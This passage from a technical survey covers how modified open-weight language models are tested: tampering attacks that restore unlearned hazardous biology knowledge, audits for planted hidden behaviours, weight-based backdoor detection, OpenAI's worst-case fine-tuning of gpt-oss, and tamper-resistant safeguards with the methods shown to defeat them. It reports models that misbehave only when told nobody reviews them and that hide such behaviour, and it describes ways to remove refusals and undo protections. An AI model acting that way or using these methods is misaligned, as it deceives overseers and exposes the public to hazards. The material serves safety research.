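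One way to limit that interval is to require new tests after a fixed amount of further training. Such a rule is easy to check and suits gradual gains in ability, but it suits the changes described here less well. Only 60 updates were enough to teach gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests in disguise, and the insecure-code models had only 40 updates in all. A rule based on what the training rewards and where its data come from would catch more of these changes. It would require new tests whenever the developer used a new coding environment or a new teacher model, however short the training was. The tests would also need to include the tasks used in the new training, since the failures in these experiments often appeared on those tasks while answers to the standard questions still showed no problem.

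## Tests that change the weights on purpose

Developers can modify a copy of a model before others do by fine-tuning it, pruning it or disturbing its internal activity, and then repeat the behavioral test. They treat the new score as evidence about the models that others could make from the same weights.

How much the new score proves depends on whether it is high or low. Suppose *S*(θ) measures how harmful a model with weights θ is, and a tester tries the modifications *U*₁ to *U*ₖ, all within a stated budget. Then

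max *S*(*U*ᵢ(θ)) ≤ the highest *S* among the reachable models.

A high score proves that the model can be modified into a harmful one, because the tester has done it, while a low score shows only that these *k* modifications did not produce one.

Testers also change weights, even in closed models, because a small modification can bring out a hidden behavior. They are then using the modified model to examine the original, so they need some reason to think the modification did not create the behavior.

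### Predicting attacks that testers have not seen

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, examined whether tampering with a model can show how well it would withstand unfamiliar prompts. They used eight unlearning methods to train copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

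The researchers attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, mostly by automatically searching for text that would bring out the lost answers. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its internal activity, one pruned its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either encyclopedia text or biology papers. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the best model from each unlearning method, using the researchers' abbreviations.

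| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The best prompt attack raised RR's accuracy by only two points, so a tester who used only prompts would have judged it almost perfect, but tampering raised its accuracy by 40 points. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model often struggled to write fluent text, so that resistance is of little use. Fine-tuning used at most 16 updates and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, one update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

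On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. As a harder check, team members at the UK AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack that they kept confidential from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. In these experiments, the fine-tuning results were therefore a rough upper limit on what prompts could extract.

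Pruning and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, which are milder forms of tampering, recovered less knowledge. But they tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks, including the confidential attack, so they could help a tester rank models. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

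All 65 models were made from a single model with 8 billion weights, and Che and colleagues warn that others may behave differently. Checkpoints from the same training run also resemble one another, so 64 successes out of 65 are weaker evidence than they would be if the models were independent. The ceiling failed five times against the confidential attack, and nothing guarantees that it will hold for the next model. The researchers repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other people had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the two kinds of attack succeed on the same models.

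### Revealing a behavior or teaching it

Training can teach a model almost anything. If a tester fine-tunes a model for long enough, a harmful answer afterward comes from the training and proves nothing about the original model.

To judge whether training taught a behavior or revealed it, testers usually measure how much training the behavior takes. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, a single update on 64 passages from biology papers can hardly have taught the facts behind a 25-point rise on a broad exam. It's much more plausible that the knowledge was still in the weights and that unlearning had only blocked access to it. A tester could check this directly by giving the same update to a model that never learned the biology. If that model's accuracy stayed near 25%, the tester could rule out that the update had taught the facts.

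Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) build such controls into a four-step audit in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

1. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behavior, such as flattering a user whose reasoning is wrong.
2. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on them with LoRA, usually for 100 updates, but lets only a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the added weights change.
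3. Another language model scores how strongly the copy shows the behavior on new prompts. The auditor divides this score by the score of a copy in which all the added weights could change. A result of 1 means that the restricted training worked as well as the full training.
4. The auditor repeats the procedure on a control model that probably lacks the behavior, or on the same model with control behaviors that it probably lacks.

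The test depends on limiting how many of the added weights can change. If all of them can, the control model learns the behavior too, and the difference between the two models disappears. If too few can, neither model learns anything. Between these extremes, a model that already misbehaves in some narrow setting seems to need only a small change to its weights to misbehave everywhere.

Kane and colleagues first tested the method on five models made from Qwen3-8B. Each had one hidden behavior, which appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. One model flattered bad reasoning, and another left out obvious dangers. Five control models were trained on the same prompts but learned to respond well to all of them. The researchers then tried ten prompt-based probes on every model and collected 100 responses to each. Five probes supplied the beginning of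 the model's response, and five asked the model to play a character other than an assistant. The hidden behavior appeared equally often in the models that had it and in their controls. A probe that mentioned the missing review would have triggered the behavior, but an auditor would have had to guess that condition.

In all five pairs, limited-parameter fine-tuning with 5% of the parameters free to change made the model with a hidden behavior learn that behavior more strongly than its control did. For most of the behaviors, the difference was largest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. The researchers also trained each of the five models on examples of all five behaviors. In four of the models, limited-parameter fine-tuning worked nearly as well as full fine-tuning only when the examples matched the model's own hidden behavior.

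The method also worked on models that the researchers had not built. They tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models trained to have a hidden behavior and then not to confess it. The method's training examples only had to be related to the hidden behavior. For example, for a model with hidden doubts about AI legislation, the researchers used examples that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. When 10% to 20% of the parameters could change, the method distinguished the seven models from the original Qwen3-14B.

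Kane and colleagues also tested behaviors that nobody had planted. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had used a large automated search to find prompts on which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claims to have run code. The same search found no prompts on which the model lashed out at users or recommended hard drugs, and these two behaviors served as controls. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behavior with 5% of the parameters free to change. The false claims reached 0.64 of the strength they reached under full training, while both controls scored 0.00.

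Faster learning does not always mean a behavior was already there. As with the two-weight models, one model may learn faster than another because of how its weights are arranged. Testing several behaviors in the same model removes this problem, because they all start from the same weights. However, some behaviors are easier to learn than others. Testing the same behavior in several models controls for how hard it is to learn.

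Kane and colleagues tested Gemma3-27b-it, a model that expresses apparent distress in long conversations. Gemma needed fewer parameters to learn to express distress than two other models did, and fewer than it needed to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds. The two comparisons together are much better evidence than either alone.

The method is not ready for use in certificates. The fraction of parameters that worked varied, even for the same behavior. Gemma's distress needed 15% to 25% in one experiment and only 5% in another. An auditor who doesn't know the right fraction has to try several, and may not know which result to believe. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behavior, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also needs examples of the suspected behavior, so it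 can't find a problem that nobody thought to look for. It does not identify the prompts that trigger the behavior.

In some cases, fine-tuning neither clearly teaches a behavior nor clearly reveals one. The preference for acacia trees, for example, appeared only after both rounds of fine-tuning, and it isn't clear that the first round taught it or that the second revealed it. In practice, someone who will run the model after the update needs to know how little training it takes to produce the behavior.

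### Reading the weights and activations

Testers can avoid teaching a model anything new by inspecting it without training it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weights changed most. They take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model processes ordinary text, they record the lowest and highest alignment between its internal activity and each direction. They flag any later text that produces an alignment outside the recorded range.

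The method's false alarm rate has an upper limit. After *n* − 1 ordinary texts, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low for a given direction is at most about 2/*n*. If the method tracks *t* directions, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls below 1% after 256,000 texts. The calculation adds the chances for each direction as if no two directions ever raised the same false alarm, so the true rate should be lower.

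Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with planted backdoors, secret phrases that switch off refusals. In eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, it flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts with the phrase. In the ninth it flagged only 66.7%, below the range the researchers claim for all nine. They suggest that the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary text, and they got a much better result with other words. False alarms stayed below 1%. The method was less consistent with unlearned models, flagging 91% and 95% of responses about the removed topics in two of them but only 36% in a third.

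This approach suits monitoring better than testing before release. It can flag a secret phrase when someone uses it, but it can't find a backdoor if the phrase never appears in the text. It also depends on having the base model. With a fine-tuned model's weights alone, the results ranged from perfect detection to almost none. An attacker can also use the same directions. Zhong and Raghunathan adjusted an unlearned model's activity along them and recovered 77% of its original performance on WMDP-Bio.

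*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a faster check, taking 10 to 40 seconds, for whether someone has removed a model's safety training. The tool gives the model 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as one about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. It measures how far apart the model's internal activity is for the harmful and harmless prompts. A model passes if the distance is more than 3.5 standard deviations.

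The scan classified 10 of 14 models (71%) correctly when Messenger set the thresholds without using the model under test. With so few models, the 95% interval for that accuracy runs from about 42% to 92%. The individual measurements are also uncertain, with a typical interval 3.4 standard deviations wide, almost as large as the pass mark itself. The distance correlated only loosely with how often a model complied with harmful requests (−0.55). One model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its maker had fine-tuned to remove refusals, passed easily with a score of 5.45, yet it complied with 97% of harmful requests, which a short behavioral test would have caught. Messenger concludes that scans of this kind cannot detect fine-tuning that changes a model's behavior but leaves its internal activity arranged as before.

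### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, it matters less whether further training teaches the model a harmful ability or reveals one it already had. An attacker gets a harmful model either way, and cares about how much work that takes and whether starting from another available model would take less.

OpenAI tried to answer both questions before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They note that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars,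 but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The study therefore covers the modified models that such an attacker could produce.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward answers to unsafe requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero with little loss of general ability, which fits the results of TamperBench. They then trained the model in dangerous skills. For biology, it practiced with a web browser and with expert data, including laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For cybersecurity, it practiced on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles. The researchers left out a third category, AI self-improvement, because they judged the model to be far from dangerous in it and thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

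They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the released version scored zero on long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house benchmarks and did worse on the other three. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most of the benchmarks at least one other open-weight model scored close to the released gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other open models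 or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerates the lead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and misuse of tools, which the model had already been trained extensively to avoid.

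These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release may add slightly to the biological capabilities that open models already offer.

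### Outside review of the study

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11. It declined, for example, to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation, because it expected little further gain.

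METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

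METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations carried out. In response to one of them, OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors to the training data. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds in advance for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. This is a serious gap because an outsider can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3, but can't check how close either model was to the "High" threshold.

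METR also describes a risk that the study did not cover. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and someone with far less money could continue from there, so neither would have to pay for all the retraining. People who build on each other's modifications may be able to produce a much wider range of models than any one of them could alone.

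### What a failed attempt shows

The gpt-oss study's evidence of safety comes from failed attempts, which limit the danger only for the methods and budget that the testers used. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they might have fallen short of the model's maximum. Their training data were limited, and the cybersecurity data included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only simple tools. They also did not continue pretraining on the biology documents that they had filtered out, though they found some evidence that this would not help much. In biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a similar model whose developers had not reduced the biology data in the same way.

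A failure to raise a model's score is more informative when several different methods fail. In cybersecurity, the researchers also trained the model on another model's successful solutions and let it choose among several possible next steps. Neither these methods nor repeated attempts at the same puzzle improved the score by more than four points or would have brought the model up to o3's level. A failure is also more informative when we know the method can succeed. The biology training raised scores on several benchmarks, so that procedure can find improvements when they exist. There was no similar success in cybersecurity to show that the training worked, so the failure there is somewhat harder to interpret.

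How to interpret a model's failure also depends on the threat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws on private computers could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery long before the last one.

Testers also can't infer an attacker's failure rate from their own failed modifications. When Che and colleagues tried nine fine-tuning recipes on the TAR model, only one raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. A tester who tried five of the nine at random would have had a 4/9 (44%) chance of missing that recipe, and an attacker could keep trying after the tester stopped.

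A failed attempt also becomes weaker evidence with time. Published weights stay the same while training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so a budget that was too small in 2025 may be enough later. A developer can still certify the result if it states the limits of the test. OpenAI could certify that reinforcement learning with its 2025 methods, on the stated data and with a budget of millions of dollars, did not bring gpt-oss to "High" in biology or cybersecurity. Outsiders could check that claim only if OpenAI published the thresholds.

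## Safeguards meant to survive modification

OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning to measure how harmful an attacker could make gpt-oss. Other researchers try to prepare a model's weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning takes longer, costs more or achieves less. They can't stop an attacker with unlimited resources, so they aim to raise the cost of recovery, which is what an attacker must spend to restore an ability or behavior that the developer removed or suppressed.

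The attacker's alternatives limit how much such a safeguard can achieve. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who can change every weight but won't use a significant fraction of the computing that pretraining took. Anyone willing to use that much could train a model without safeguards. Starting from an unprotected open-weight model may also take less computing than removing the safeguard.

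### Measuring the cost of recovery

Researchers usually measure recovery time, the number of updates an attack needs to push the model's score on the harmful task past a threshold. A tester fixes an attack *A* (the data, the training method, the learning rate and the weights that may change) and runs it on the released weights θ. As with rescaled versions of a model, a guarantee that covers several attacks can be no longer than the recovery time of the fastest one.

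The number of updates is only part of what an attack requires. An attack with 293 updates on four examples each needs 1,172 examples, which may be hard to find on a rare subject. The amount of computation depends on the number of updates, the amount of text in each and the size of the model. Attackers also usually need the model to keep its general ability, and so do developers. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with noise would make the model highly resistant to attack but also worthless.

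Update counts can also mislead if the tester doesn't tune the learning rate. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attached a small trainable layer to a frozen copy of Pythia-160M and made 14 versions that differed only in a scale factor *s*. All 14 gave identical outputs, which contained no information about the correct answers. At one fixed learning rate, the version with *s* = 1 recovered after a median of one update and the version with *s* = 0.02 after 306. Versions with *s* of 0.015 or less had not recovered after 500. But each update's effect on the outputs is proportional to *s*², so an attacker can remove this resistance by dividing the learning rate by *s*², which makes any version with a positive *s* learn exactly as the version with *s* = 1 did.

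Most tests measure a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead follow it through the whole fine-tuning run. After *t* updates, its tamper resistance score is

TRS(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*).

The score is safety multiplied by capability. Safety is the share of questions the model gets wrong on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Because the two are multiplied, a model that loses much of its general ability scores low even if it is very safe. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this score over the run, which lasts 500 updates with a measurement every 100.

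Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a run of 500 updates, while their safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3, one after 50 updates and the other after 400. Tests before and after the run would give both models the same results. If we scale the length of the run to 1, the first model's TRI is 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.20, and the second's is 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.37.

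With 100 updates between tests, the measure can't distinguish a safeguard that fails after 20 updates from one that fails after 90. It also favors weak models that never knew any biology, because it doesn't separate ignorance from the effect of a safeguard. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per benchmark, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

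### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is the best-known attempt to make a language model's safeguards resist fine-tuning. The developer simulates a fine-tuning attack during training, in four steps.

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, which does not itself need to resist tampering.
2. It fine-tunes copies of the model on harmful data for 64 updates, choosing the attacks at random from a prepared set.
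3. It measures how the attacked copies perform on the harmful subject and calculates a change to the original weights that would make such attacks less successful.
4. It combines this with a change that preserves general ability, updates the original weights, and returns to step 2.

Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the loop 750 times on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress hazardous knowledge. The loop looks for weights θ that minimize

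λ₁ · E[*L*_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *L*_retain(θ).

E is the average over the simulated attacks. The loss *L*_TR is low if the model still performs badly on the harmful subject after an attack. The loss *L*_retain is low if the model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to that of the starting model. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1 for biology and cybersecurity, and λ₁ to 3 and λ₂ to 1 for chemistry.

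Calculating the gradient exactly would require tracing how each weight affects all 64 updates of an attack, which may not be feasible. Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked weights as θ + δ and treat δ, the change made by the attack, as a constant. They can then calculate the gradient at θ + δ and apply it directly to θ. This shortcut ignores how a change in θ would alter δ.

The choice of *L*_TR made a large difference. Earlier work had used the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, so the defender tried to make it as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this can make training diverge, because the attacker's loss has no upper limit. They also found that the model learned to make the loss rise sharply during the first few updates of an attack, after which it fell and stayed low. They instead chose to maximize entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability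 over the possible next tokens. Entropy has a maximum, reached when the model considers every token equally likely. With this goal, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every stage.

The researchers then attacked the finished models with up to 26 fine-tuning recipes, many of which they had not used in training. The table shows accuracy on the three parts of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and on general knowledge questions from other subjects.

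| Subject | Undefended model | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

RMU, an unlearning method, lowered biology accuracy to 31.2%, but the same attacks raised it to 64.9% on average. TAR resisted the attacks much better, but lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. TAR helped less with refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

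TAR's protection varied widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the TAR model at 30% accuracy or below, close to guessing. The other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%, and the most effective came within three points of the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning and some learning rates that differed from those in its training. They hypothesize that further training against such attacks could easily fix this. They also report that they could patch particular weaknesses, but each patch covers only the attacks the developer has thought of.

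### What other researchers found

The claims for TAR became more modest between versions of the paper. In their preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 updates and called tamper resistance "a tractable problem". In the 2025 version, they claim resistance to hundreds of updates, and their attacks use 500 by default. They also thank five researchers for discussions, all of whom co-wrote *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Rosati, Carbo and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that existing safeguards have shown limited robustness when attackers adapt their fine-tuning to them.

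Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured recovery times by fine-tuning nine treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology until accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60%. They used five learning rates and three random seeds. The table gives the range of average recovery times across the four higher learning rates.

| Treatment | Accuracy at release | Updates to regain 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 10–30 |
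| ELM | 20.4% | 20–33 |
| RR | 25.1% | 23–33 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23–40 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30–40 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 30–63 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40–66 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 43–73 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 50–223 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66–126 |

The 223 for GradDiff comes from a setting where average final accuracy was only 57.4%, so at least one run never reached the threshold. Elsewhere, every treated model recovered within about 130 updates. At the lowest learning rate, however, seven of the nine had not regained 60% after 510 updates, and the TAR model had reached only 30.7%. Testing only at that rate would have suggested that most of these safeguards worked.

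TAR does delay recovery. The TAR model needed roughly three to seven times as many updates as the untreated one at the same learning rate. This is consistent with the result of Che and colleagues, whose attacks lasted at most 16 updates and raised the TAR model's accuracy only to 36%. But a hundred updates are easy for an attacker to run, and *TamperBench* found that TAR also reduces a model's general ability.

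Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models by TRI and also found little benefit from current defenses. The TAR version of Llama 3 8B came last, at 0.145 (the paper also gives 0.161, still the lowest). Its average safety was 0.917, whereas guessing on four-choice questions would give 0.75. Accuracy so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, and its average capability of 0.144 supports this.

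The best of the three defended models, which used latent adversarial training, scored 0.321. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and changing the number of examples per update from 8 to 4 altered its score by 0.022. The defended model's 0.005 advantage is too small to distinguish from such variation. Phi-3-Mini, a small model without any of these defenses, had the highest score, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made synthetic training data may explain this, but they did not test the idea.

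All of these experiments used fine-tuning, which may not be the easiest way to tamper with a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines attacks that manipulate prompts or a model's internal activity and require no training. One of the three models it covered had been through safety pretraining, and another had a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. The attacks substantially increased harmful responses on safety benchmarks. A long recovery time therefore protects a model only against fine-tuning.

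### Making harmful training damage the model

A safeguard could also make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which proposed blocking a model from adapting to a harmful task without impairing its intended use, so that an attacker would need more computing, data and skill. The paper demonstrated this on a BERT-style language model using meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will respond to later training. It also found that simply penalizing a model for doing well on the harmful task did not make it significantly harder to adapt. TAR builds on this work but uses an entropy loss instead of reversing the attacker's loss.

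Neither method requires the model to lose general ability. A stronger safeguard would make harmful training cause that loss. If *g*_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful data and *g*_r is the gradient of the loss on ordinary text, one small update on harmful data with step size η changes the ordinary loss by about −η *g*_h·*g*_r. Normally this product is small or positive, so harmful training leaves general ability intact or improves it. If a defender could arrange the weights so that the product were strongly negative, each step toward the harmful ability would also reduce the model's general ability.

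An attacker gains nothing from a ruined model, so Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, following the 2022 paper, count a collapse as a success for the defender. But the formula describes only the next small update. The gradients change as the weights move, so a defender would have to maintain the conflict along every path an attacker might take. Attacks that don't train the model never trigger the collapse, which is one reason such a safeguard can fail against the lower-resource attacks in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

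### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Safeguards added after training have to suppress knowledge that is already in the model's weights. A developer can avoid this problem by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Their 6.9-billion-weight models include an unfiltered version and one trained with a strong filter, so the two can be compared directly.

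Rosati, Zeng and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their recovery tests, where it resisted better than most. At the highest learning rate, it needed about 126 updates to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 20 to 66 for the nine treated Llama models. At the next highest rate, it had reached only 47.6% when the run ended after 510 updates, while the Llama models had recovered within 70. The comparison is rough because the filtered model's design and pretraining differed from Llama's, and even its unfiltered counterpart learned poorly at lower learning rates.

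A filtered model still knows some things related to the dangerous material. The filtered model scored 40.8% before any attack, well above guessing, and knowledge of ordinary biology may help with many of the questions. General pretraining also speeds up learning, as a control in the BERT-Tiny experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues shows. A pretrained model that had not been treated or trained on the news topics needed about 75 updates to learn two of them, while a model with random weights had not learned them after 1,000.

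In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published a reanalysis of the filtered and unfiltered models. They applied the function-preserving rescaling of the attention weights described earlier, then fine-tuned all the weights in a single pass over 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions, keeping another 100 for testing.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
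|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. The researchers conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect once parameterization is taken into account". Parameterization here means the choice among sets of weights that compute the same function.

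The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The matching figures, 69.3% and 68.9%, are for questions the models had just trained on, so they partly measure memory. On the test questions, rescaling narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6. With only 100 test questions, a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real advantage for filtering. The three random seeds changed only the order of the training questions, so they don't reduce this uncertainty much.

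The reanalysis also never rescales the unfiltered model to learn faster. By the researchers' theorem, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, but the table compares a tuned filtered model with an untuned unfiltered one. All runs used plain gradient descent at one learning rate and stopped after 293 updates, so the results may differ for other training methods and longer attacks. In places, the paper limits its conclusion to "these runs and budget", and it states that filtering can still be useful.

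Slow recovery under one fixed training recipe is poor evidence that dangerous knowledge is gone from a model. The slowed unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous material, yet it took longer to learn the questions than the filtered model and scored slightly lower on the test questions. A developer could therefore publish a model that still contains the dangerous knowledge and get recovery times that look like successful filtering.

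### A limit on methods that slow training

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried to give this kind of safeguard a firmer basis by asking what makes training slow. Their answer centers on curvature, how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. In a direction with curvature *h*, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η*h* at each update, at least near a minimum. If η is above 2/*h*, the error grows and training diverges.

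A single steep direction can therefore slow training along all the others. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 and another has a curvature of 1,000,000. Training is stable only if the learning rate η is below 0.000002. At η = 0.000001, the error in the flatter direction shrinks by a millionth per update, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 4.6 million updates. Without the steep direction, one update with η = 1 would be enough.

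Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), deliberately creates steep directions. The developer multiplies the strongest components of a few weight matrices by a large factor α and inserts extra layers that cancel the multiplication, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. Scores on general benchmarks moved by at most about one point. The change takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers fine-tuned a protected model on hazardous biology with α = 10,000, every run diverged at every learning rate they tried, typically after about ten updates. Three curvature-aware training methods did not get around the protection when α was high enough.

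Applied too weakly, however, these methods can make a model learn faster. With one of them, a model protected with α = 1,000 reached 53% accuracy on WMDP-Bio on average, while an unprotected model had reached only 29% when the run ended. A moderately steep direction can speed up learning, as it did in the lopsided two-weight model. The method protects the model only if the factor is large enough to make training diverge.

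The researchers then proved a limit on their own method and others like it. Under common assumptions about how a network processes its inputs, a defender can raise curvature without limit while preserving the outputs only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker who knows this can add layers and spread a large factor over them. If *k* layers share a factor *M*, each needs only the *k*th root of *M*, so three layers can produce a factor of a million with 100 each. This makes the model about *k* times larger, so the resources the attack requires grow only linearly with model size.

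The defender gains little by choosing a larger factor *M*. If training works again once each layer's factor falls to some tolerable value *m*, the attacker needs *k* = ln *M* / ln *m*, so squaring *M* only doubles *k*. In a test on SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to enlarge the protected model to about 4 times its size for α = 100,000, 6 times for 1 million and 10 times for 10 million. The required size grew faster than the formula predicts, which the researchers attribute to moderate factors in many layers multiplying together. Even so, the largest attack needed only 9.3 gigabytes of memory, and each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

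For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, a tenfold increase in size would stop most individuals. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the added cost deters only attackers with little skill or money and would not stop a government from undoing the safeguards. SpecDef's changes are also not hidden, so someone who recognizes them may not need the larger model.

The limit applies to methods that work by slowing down training. Filtering the training data can also help by making the model start further from the harmful ability. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues doubt that defenders can gain much from this, because pretrained models already start close to good solutions for most tasks. But their evidence comes from methods that tried to push a finished model's weights away from the harmful task, not from models trained without the harmful material. For guarantees against determined attackers,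 they suggest looking at conventional security, such as hardware that verifies what software it is running or encryption that permits only certain computations. These would restrict what people can do with a downloaded model, which removes part of the reason for publishing it.

### Protection against accidents

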